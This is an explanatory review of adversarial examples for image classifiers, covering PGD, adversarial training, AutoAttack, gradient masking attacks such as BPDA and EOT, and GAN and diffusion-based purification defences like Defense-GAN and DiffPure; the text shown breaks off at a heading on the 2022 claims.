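# GANs and diffusion models in adversarial robustness: defences, attacks and their limits

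## What are adversarial examples, and where could a generative model help?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would still give the right one. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can make an ordinary classifier mistake a cat for a truck, often with high confidence, by changing the photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed.

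Many of the defences failed against careful attacks. Researchers proposed generative models, which learn from a collection of data to produce new samples resembling it, as one possible remedy because a model of what natural images look like might help to undo an attacker's changes. They first tried generative adversarial networks (GANs) and later diffusion models, the technique behind many current image generators. Judging whether either kind helps requires a precise definition of an attack and of how to measure resistance to it.

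### The formal definition

Write an image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let y be its correct label. A classifier f returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call a change δ a successful adversarial perturbation if

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ,

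where Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker. This set, together with what the attacker knows about the defence, makes up the threat model. Without a limit on Δ the definition would be empty, since an attacker could simply replace the cat with a picture of a truck. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, put the human observer into the definition itself: the classifier's label must change, a human annotator's label must stay the same, and the two images must lie close together in the features that the human uses. Nobody can compute that last distance, so in practice researchers substitute a norm, a mathematical measure of the size of δ.

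Most work measures the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed under the threat model. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, with 10 and 100 classes. The usual budgets for both are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Image files usually store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8.

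That is enough to defeat an undefended network completely. An edition of the RobustBench leaderboard from about the end of 2020 lists a normally trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) but 0.00% under attack (its robust accuracy).

Norms only crudely approximate human perception. An attacker can also rotate an image slightly or shift its colours, changes that people barely notice but that may produce a large δ. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

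### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To find a harmful δ, an attacker uses the same machinery that trains the network. Training relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and on its gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the image, and moves the image so that the loss rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in small steps:

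x_new = Project( x_old + s · sign(∇L(x_old, y)) ).

Here s is the step size, and Project moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

Suppose a colour value is 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. The attack began at a random point in this range and has reached 127, and its step size is 2. If the derivative of the loss with respect to this value is +0.03, the attack moves the value up to 129, because it uses only the derivative's sign, and the projection then brings it back to 128. If the derivative were −0.03, the value would move to 125. PGD does this for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Each change is tiny, but all of them push the loss upward. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of the full size ε.

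Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over training images. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice the trainer runs PGD on every batch of images against the current network, updates the weights on the results, and repeats. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still use this recipe on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.

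PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the maxima had very similar loss values, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. The 2020 edition of RobustBench lists the network at 44.04% accuracy under a much more thorough test, a small drop by the standards of the field.

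The objective penalises errors only for changes inside Δ, so training against one norm leaves out most of the changes that another norm permits. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack within that limit can move a single colour value by 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ attack can move it by only 8. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. A defence that never trains on a particular attack might avoid this problem, which is a large part of the appeal of generative models.

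### How researchers measure robustness

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images for which no δ in Δ causes an error. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss a δ that causes an error. Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound, often far below the true value.

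The usual assumption is white-box access, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but cannot predict each draw. A black-box attacker knows less, and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Unlike a standard white-box attack, an adaptive attack is designed to defeat one particular defence.

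Plain PGD can overestimate a network's robustness even with full access to it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. If a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops changing the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein showed that dividing a published model's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

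They responded with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by a gap between top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases (all but one with a version that uses slightly more computation). For 13 models,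 the figure was more than ten percentage points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but did not claim that passing it proves a defence is robust.

RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so an attacker can still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right. Robustness also lowers clean accuracy. The same model's clean accuracy is 5.90 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and models on this list trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by 7.59 points on average. The gap grows with the difficulty of the task, averaging 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

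Each list tests a model under the threat model it was trained for, so a high rank doesn't show that the model is robust under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points across ten RobustBench models.

The maintainers of RobustBench do not accept every kind of defence, and their rule shapes the evidence on generative models more than any single result. Croce and colleagues exclude three groups:

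- classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, for instance because they round the input to a few levels;
- classifiers that make random choices when they process an image;
- classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each input.

In their experience such features mostly obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Randomness adds noise to the attacker's gradients and makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the same image may get different labels on different runs. An optimisation loop makes gradients very hard or nearly impossible to compute. Croce and colleagues promised to lift the restrictions if somebody found a reliable standard test, but Huang and colleagues describe the exclusion of randomness and optimisation loops as still in force in 2026. Defences that clean an image with a GAN or a diffusion model usually involve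 one or the other, so they are not eligible for the leaderboard. Their robustness figures come from separate papers, whose attacks vary widely in strength.

### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

A defence masks its gradients if it looks robust only because an attacker who follows them fails to find adversarial examples that do exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, using the threat models from the original papers.

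They distinguish three causes. Gradients are "shattered" if a step in the defence is non-differentiable or numerically unstable, which leaves the attacker with a wrong gradient or none. They are stochastic if the defence randomises the input or the network, so that a gradient computed on one run is unreliable for the next. They vanish or explode if the defence feeds its output back through a network many times, which amounts to one extremely deep network.

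For shattered gradients Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose that a defence first passes the image through a cleaning step g and then through a classifier f. A cleaning step should leave an image nearly as it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is close to that of a function that does nothing. The attacker runs the true defence forwards and ignores g on the way back:

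∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

The gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples. The forward pass has to use the real g. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

Against randomness the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which aims at the defence's average behaviour. If t is one random draw of the defence's transformation, then

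∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ the mean of the gradients from H separate runs.

A larger H gives a steadier gradient but requires more computation. An attack of 100 steps that averages 20 runs at each step needs 2,000 gradient computations for one image, each through the entire defence.

An attacker can avoid vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and describes them with a function that is easy to differentiate, so there is no need to differentiate through the loop.

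BPDA relies on an approximation, so a defence may survive it only because the approximation is poor. This matters for diffusion models. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) argue in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that this has happened repeatedly to defences that clean an image in many small random steps. Such defences are differentiable in principle, but storing every intermediate image takes so much memory that evaluators used approximate gradients instead and overestimated robustness. Using too few random runs can also distort the result.

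Some symptoms of masking are visible without a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger budget brings no more success;
- an attack without any budget fails on some images.

None of these should occur if the attack is working properly, but their absence proves little. A defence's designer would have to rule out every attack to prove that it is robust, whereas a single successful attack refutes it.

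### GANs and diffusion models

A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator, as Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) explain in *Generative Models for Security*. The generator G turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers from a simple fixed distribution, into an image G(z). The discriminator estimates whether an image comes from the training data or from the generator. The two networks train at the same time. The discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. If one network gets far ahead of the other, learning stalls. Even when the two are balanced, mode collapse can occur, in which the generator repeatedly produces a few convincing images and misses most of the variety in the data.

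G is useful to a defender because it can produce only a limited set of images, which look natural if training succeeds. But a basic GAN has no component that takes an existing photograph x and returns the code z that would reproduce it. The defender has to search for z, typically by gradient descent on the distance between G(z) and x, and RobustBench excludes this kind of optimisation loop. If the GAN suffers from mode collapse, some ordinary photographs may also have no code that reproduces them well.

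Diffusion models work by adding noise and learning to remove it. The forward process mixes an image x with Gaussian noise over many time steps t:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise.

α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. At α_t = 0.9, the image retains about 95% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A network learns to predict the noise from x_t and t by minimising the squared error. Many versions also receive a class label or text description, so a user can request a particular kind of image.

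The predicted noise yields two further quantities. Solving the formula above for x gives an estimate of the clean image in a single step:

estimate of x = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · predicted noise) / √α_t.

Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − α_t) gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of log p(x_t), where p is the probability density of noisy images at time t. The score points towards images that are more probable under the training data.

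The reverse process starts from a noisy image and removes the noise gradually. In the common discrete version, with β_t as the share of noise that the forward process adds at step t, each reverse step is

x_{t−1} = ( x_t − β_t / √(1 − α_t) · predicted noise ) / √(1 − β_t) + a little fresh noise.

A continuous version replaces the steps with a stochastic differential equation in which the score appears directly. The reverse process can generate a new image from pure noise, or turn a moderately noisy photograph into a clean image similar to the original. Fresh noise makes every run different, and a run may call the network dozens or hundreds of times. A diffusion model is therefore both random and very deep, which are two of the three conditions under which gradients mislead an attacker.

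### Five uses of a generative model

The most direct use of a generative model is as a purifier, which cleans each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Defense-GAN (2018) did this with a GAN and DiffPure (2022) with a diffusion model. The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier learns from clean images alone, so it is not tied to one perturbation norm as adversarial training is. However, cleaning every image is slow, and the purifier's randomness and iterative steps make robustness hard to measure.

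A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. Huang and colleagues summarise the usual method, which adds noise to the image, removes it once for each possible class, and chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. The computation required grows with the number of classes, which makes a full test on ImageNet impractical.

A third role for a generative model is to help prove that a classifier is robust. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the result. This works only if the classifier copes with heavy noise, and a diffusion model placed in front of it can remove most of the noise.

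Generative models can also supply training images. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines while the training loss keeps falling, and additional images counteract this. Huang and colleagues train with up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10, whose own training set has 50,000. The trained classifier contains no generative model, so it is deterministic, needs no extra computation to run and is eligible for RobustBench.

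Attackers can also use generative models. Bauer and Bindschaedler describe models that produce adversarial examples without perturbing an existing photograph. The attacker searches the generator's latent codes for a natural-looking image that the classifier gets wrong. Because there is no original to compare it to, a limit on pixel changes does not apply, and the only remaining test is whether people agree on what the image shows.

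## Did GANs make classifiers robust?

GANs used as purifiers did not make classifiers robust. APE-GAN (2017) and Defense-GAN (2018) both lost nearly all their reported protection once researchers attacked the generator and classifier as one system. GANs worked somewhat better when they supplied material for adversarial training, though the evidence is thin. Defense-GAN took more than one attempt to break, and the reasons it failed also matter for later diffusion purifiers.

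### How Defense-GAN cleans an image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images only. They chose a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with a different loss that makes training more stable. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the code whose generated image comes closest to it:

z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖².

The classifier receives G(z*) and never sees x itself. Since no formula gives z*, the defence approximates it:

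1. Draw R random codes.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between G(z) and x.
3. Keep the code with the smallest distance.
4. Classify the image that the generator produces from this code.

The design assumes that a well-trained generator can reproduce almost any clean image, so cleaning should reduce accuracy only slightly. It also assumes that the generator can't reproduce an attacker's changes, because they don't resemble anything in the training data. Samangouei and colleagues support the first assumption with a convergence result that holds under ideal conditions, but the second is only a hypothesis.

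Accuracy depends heavily on the settings. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, a single random start with 100 steps gave 70.35% accuracy on clean images, while 20 starts gave 99.66%. Restarts help because they make the search less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. More steps always improved accuracy on clean images but not on attacked ones. With ten restarts, accuracy under attack rose from 79.55% at 25 steps to 93.32% at 400, then fell to 90.81% at 1,600, because a long search also starts to reproduce the attacker's changes. Samangouei and colleagues concede that these settings may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

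In the longest search timed, cleaning one small grey image with ten restarts took 0.675 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, cleaning the 10,000 MNIST test images would take nearly two hours. The delay also makes the defence harder to test, since a 100-step attack that runs the full search at each step needs over a minute per image.

### The original results

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. They used three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a variant that starts with a random step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 change that causes an error. Without a defence, the fast gradient sign method cut MNIST accuracy to between 2.2% and 33.1%. With Defense-GAN, MNIST accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% across all three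 attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with Defense-GAN was between 62.9% and 89.6% under the fast gradient sign method.

Some of these figures look suspicious in hindsight. The Defense-GAN paper also reports results for a black-box attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute classifier and transfers adversarial examples from it. For one Fashion-MNIST classifier, Defense-GAN kept 87.9% accuracy against the white-box fast gradient sign method, but only 58.6% and 47.9% against black-box versions with the same perturbation budget. When a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, it is a sign of gradient masking.

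Athalye and colleagues noticed another symptom. The defence's designers had attacked it by "unrolling" the search, which means treating all its steps as layers of one deep network and differentiating through them. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on the size of the change, yet it caused errors on at most 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest.

### Two attacks on Defense-GAN

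Athalye and colleagues first considered an idealised defence that always finds the nearest image the generator can produce. Such a defence leaves any image already in the generator's range unchanged. The attacker can therefore use a change of variables and search over codes directly:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier errs and c sets the balance between the two aims. The attack succeeded on every image it was tried on, with changes 1.46 times as large on average as those needed against an unprotected classifier.

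These images did not fool Defense-GAN in practice because its search is imperfect. Even when the generator can reproduce an image exactly, the search often returns a slightly different one that the classifier labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55% but did not show whether the remaining robustness was real.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, settled the question in a revision dated 2019. They also searched among the generator's images, but required the error to survive small random shifts:

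maximise over z: E[ m(G(z) + σu) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051.

Here u is a random direction of length 1, σ is the size of the shift, and m is the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score. The attack averages over 100 random shifts at each step, which is an application of EOT. The shifts imitate the inaccuracy of Defense-GAN's search, so the classifier still errs if the search ends at a neighbouring image. The attacker need not run or differentiate the search.

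| Attack on Defense-GAN, MNIST | Steps in the defence's search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Three white-box attacks by Samangouei and colleagues | 200 | 91.6% to 98.9% |
| BPDA, by Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 | 55% |
| Latent search with random shifts, by Jalal and colleagues | 20,000 | 3% |
| The same, with the defence's original settings | 200 | 5% |

With the original settings, the search is short and its results vary more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried several larger values of σ for each image.

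These attacks allow large changes to the image. The limit of 0.0051 is the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the 784 pixels, so the length is about 4.0, whereas Athalye and colleagues needed only 1.45 on average to fool an unprotected classifier. But the original evaluation allowed a change of 0.3 in every pixel, which can reach a length of 8.4. The 3% figure therefore refutes the robustness claimed for Defense-GAN, although it does not show that the defence has no effect against very small changes.

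### Why the defence failed

Defense-GAN's results combine three problems that need different remedies.

A GAN's generator cannot reproduce every clean image. Samangouei and colleagues trained some classifiers on original images and others on the GAN's reconstructions, and in theory expected them to perform equally well. With 200 search steps and ten restarts, their accuracy on clean images differed by about 1.5 percentage points on MNIST but by 7.7 points on Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier trained on originals reached only 83.73%. The reconstructions of clothing evidently lose details that the classifier uses. A better generator or a longer search would reduce this loss.

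Neither a better search nor a more capable generator would remove adversarial images that lie within the generator's range. Athalye and colleagues found such images close to the digits they attacked, and a perfect search would return them unchanged. The generator learns which images are plausible, but the classifier can still be wrong about a plausible image. A more capable generator may even weaken the defence, because it can reproduce more of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

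The hidden gradients made the evaluation unreliable and added no real protection. Accuracy under attack fell from more than 90% to 55% and then to 3% because the attacks improved, while the defence stayed essentially the same. BPDA probably stalled because it approximates the search with a function that returns its input unchanged. This assumes that every pixel change reaches the classifier, but the search discards many small changes because they take the image outside the generator's range.

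### From digits to natural images

Defense-GAN reported no results on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues tested it only on MNIST. The most complex images in the original paper were celebrity faces, cropped to 64 by 64 pixels, which the classifiers had to label by gender. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy with the defence was between 74.7% and 82.1%, down from about 95% for unprotected classifiers on clean images. Cropped faces are far more uniform than the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, which appear in many poses and against many backgrounds. The defence can work on these images only if the GAN has a code for each one and the search finds it.

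Natural images also leave less room for reconstruction errors. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, measured the average ℓ2 change needed to make an unprotected classifier output a chosen wrong label. It was 2.04 on MNIST and 0.43 on CIFAR-10, even though a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many pixel values. A purifier for CIFAR-10 must therefore remove much smaller changes while preserving much finer detail.

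The closest test of the idea on natural images was PixelDefend, another defence from 2018, which used a PixelCNN instead of a GAN. A PixelCNN is a network that predicts an image one pixel at a time, and PixelDefend used it to search for a highly probable image near the input. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with BPDA. They also found that placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than the classifier alone.

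### A repair through adversarial training

Jalal and colleagues used the generator to find a classifier's mistakes and then trained the classifier to avoid them. Suppose that every real image lies within a distance η of some image the generator can produce, and that an attacker can move a real image by at most ε. The attacked image then lies within η + ε of the generator's range, so by the triangle inequality, the generated images nearest to the original and to its attacked version are at most 2η + 2ε apart. If a classifier gave the same answer for any two generated images within that distance of each other, no such attack could change its answer for a real image once the image was projected, meaning replaced with the nearest generated one.

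They started with a network adversarially trained with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They searched for 50 pairs of codes whose images were close together but which the classifier labelled differently, took one training step to bring its predictions on each pair together, and then ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this cycle about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, so the MNIST result is not strictly evidence about GANs.

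Against 40-step PGD with a budget of 1.5, the final classifier kept 96.26% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 89.93% for ordinary adversarial training and 91.88% for TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. At a budget of 2.5, larger than any used in training, the final classifier kept 95.21%, while ordinary adversarial training fell to 76.09% and TRADES to 69.59%.

In that last comparison, the network loses only about one point when the budget grows by two-thirds. It may be very robust, or its gradients may prevent PGD from finding successful attacks. AutoAttack did not yet exist, and the reported comparison uses only PGD with 40 or 100 steps, with no gradient-free attack to tell the two explanations apart.

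The repair also depends on a good generator. If the generator reproduces natural images poorly, η is large, and the training pairs may differ in ways that ought to change the label. When Jalal and colleagues trained a gender classifier on celebrity faces, their search often produced pairs with small but meaningful differences, such as in facial hair. Training lowered the share of pairs with conflicting labels from 57% to 22%, but some of those conflicts may have been justified. On MNIST, using too many generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts until it guessed at random.

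### APE-GAN and Rob-GAN

In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) avoided the slow search by using a generator that restores an attacked image in a single pass. They trained it on clean images paired with copies altered by the fast gradient sign method. The generator's loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the squared pixel difference between the restored and clean images, and 0.3 to a term that rewards fooling a discriminator, which tries to tell restored images from clean ones.

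APE-GAN greatly reduced error rates in tests where the attacker didn't know about the defence. Shen and colleagues computed the attacks against the classifier alone, then passed the images through the generator. The ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack produced an error rate of 100% on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, and APE-GAN reduced this to 30.5%. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 99.7% to 26.1%, not far above the unprotected classifier's 22.9% on clean images.

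Carlini and Wagner applied the same attack to APE-GAN's generator and the classifier together. It succeeded on 100% of images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and needed no special technique because the generator is an ordinary differentiable network. APE-GAN made the attack somewhat harder, raising the average change needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. In the attacked images they examined, the restored version was further from the original (5.8 on average) than the attacked version was (4.3), because the attack had made the generator amplify the harmful changes.

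*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) trains a generator together with a discriminator that both recognises generated images and assigns each image a class. Before the discriminator sees a real image, PGD alters the image to raise the discriminator's loss. The method thus combines adversarial training with an ordinary GAN, and it does not use a purifier.

Liu and Hsieh found that adversarial training keeps the loss insensitive to small changes around training images, while the loss keeps growing more sensitive around test images. To close this gap, they added generated images, which give the network more points at which to learn stable predictions. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a strong attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. The gain is modest, but it does not depend on a search or on randomness that could obstruct the attacker's gradients. Adversarial training on generated images later became a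 productive line of research, mainly with diffusion models.

### GAN defences in 2025 and 2026

GANs remain common in defences for computer networks and other security systems, often as detectors. A typical detector learns what normal data look like and flags inputs it cannot reconstruct well. Samangouei and colleagues proposed the same test for images, flagging an image x when it is far from its reconstruction G(z*). The test worked well when the search for z* used many restarts and steps, but small changes to an image were hard to detect without frequent false alarms.

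An adaptive attacker can evade such a detector by using an adversarial image from the generator's own range. Its reconstruction error can be close to zero, so no useful threshold will catch it. Jalal and colleagues considered a defence that rejects inputs far from the generator's range and classifies the reconstructions of the rest. They report that their attack reduces the defence's accuracy to 0%, assuming the attacker can also influence which code the search returns.

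Few recent papers on security data appear to put their methods through a comparable test. The revised version of *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews 289 publications on GAN defences, covering January 2021 to June 2026. Of these, 200 (about 69%) concern anomaly or threat detection, and 179 of those 200 describe their main threat only in general terms or not at all. If a paper doesn't specify the attacker, readers cannot tell what an adaptive attack would be allowed to change. The review also found that studies evaluate adaptive attackers far less consistently than offline predictive performance.

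Many of these papers use GANs for purposes other than resisting adversarial examples. Some use them to generate more examples of rare attacks so that a detector has enough to learn from, and others to share data without exposing private records. High accuracy on an ordinary test set can show that the added examples helped, but it is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the detector. That robustness is also harder to measure than it is for images, because altered network traffic must still follow the protocol and altered malware must still run, and a pixel norm captures neither condition.

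The experiments have other weaknesses. Of the 231 publications with original experiments, 89.6% compare their method with an alternative, but only 13.4% explicitly remove components to see which produced the improvement. Only 6.9% report repeated runs, and 7.4% provide public code or other materials. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues looked for results to combine across studies, but none of the 150 candidate comparisons had sufficiently similar data splits and preprocessing. They classify 45.3% of all the publications as offline proofs of concept, and no publication demonstrates sustained use in a working system.

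## How does diffusion purification work?

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any changes an attacker made. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure avoids the latent-code search that made Defense-GAN slow and hard to test. Researchers disagree about why the method helps. Nie and colleagues argue that it recovers something close to the clean original. Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that it usually moves an image further from the original, and they attribute much of the measured benefit to randomness that the attacker cannot predict.

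### The DiffPure algorithm

In DiffPure, time t runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. The main setting is t*, the time at which the defence stops adding noise. To classify an image x_a, which an attacker may have altered, DiffPure does the following:

1. Add noise up to time t* with the forward-process formula: x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0.
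3. Classify the resulting image.

Here α(t) = exp(−∫β), with the integral running from 0 to t. The function β sets how quickly noise accumulates, and Nie and colleagues let it rise linearly with time. They run the reverse process in small steps of length h = 0.001:

x(t − h) = x(t) + ½ β(t) · [x(t) + 2 s(x(t), t)] · h + √(β(t) · h) · z.

Here s is the network's estimate of the score. The x(t) term reverses the shrinking of the image in the first stage, and z is fresh noise. With t* = 0.1, the reverse process takes 100 steps, each of which calls the network.

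### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues justify the first stage with a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. Under mild smoothness conditions,

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ β(t) · ∫ p_t(x) · ‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² dx ≤ 0.

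The integral averages the squared difference between the two scores, so it cannot be negative. More noise therefore always brings the two distributions closer, until they coincide.

The theorem does not establish how quickly this happens, and it applies to whole populations of images. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that it does not guarantee that a purified photograph keeps its class. With enough noise, every photograph turns into the same static, and the reverse process then produces a natural image unrelated to the input.

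A second theorem describes this cost. If x is the clean image, δ the attacker's change and x̂ the purified image, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S,

where γ is half the integral of β up to t*, C depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and S limits the size of the score. The last two terms grow with t*, which is the argument for keeping it small. However, the bound includes the full length of δ at every t*, so it never shows that purification brings an image closer to the original.

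On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* depends on the attack, even though the diffusion model is trained independently of it. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 0.15 on ImageNet.

### A worked example

The usual linear schedule raises β from 0.1 to 20. Its integral up to t* = 0.1 is about 0.11, so α(t*) is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. The standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make to it.

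A measurement by Liu and Wei agrees with this calculation. After noising, their CIFAR-10 images were on average a distance of 8.98 from the clean originals on the 0 to 1 scale. Dividing by the square root of 3,072 (the number of values in an image) and doubling for the wider scale gives 0.32.

Along its own direction, the attack remains large relative to the noise because the attacker changes all 3,072 values in a coordinated way. A change that uses the full budget has a length of 0.063 × √3,072, or about 3.5, which noising shrinks to 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in every direction, so the attack shifts the image by about ten standard deviations. Anyone who had both the clean and attacked images could tell which one a noised image came from, with less than a one in a million chance of error.

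The PGD perturbations that Liu and Wei measured had an average length of 1.08 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, about 62% of the maximum the attack budget allows. That is still about six standard deviations away. Reducing a full-budget attack to one standard deviation would require a t* of about 0.5, where the image keeps only 28% of its amplitude.

Noise at t* = 0.1 therefore cannot hide the attack by itself, so the denoiser has to remove the attack. The second theorem gives little assurance that it will, because for a CIFAR-10 image at this setting, the middle term of the bound alone is more than 26, over seven times the length of the largest possible attack.

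### The claims of 2022

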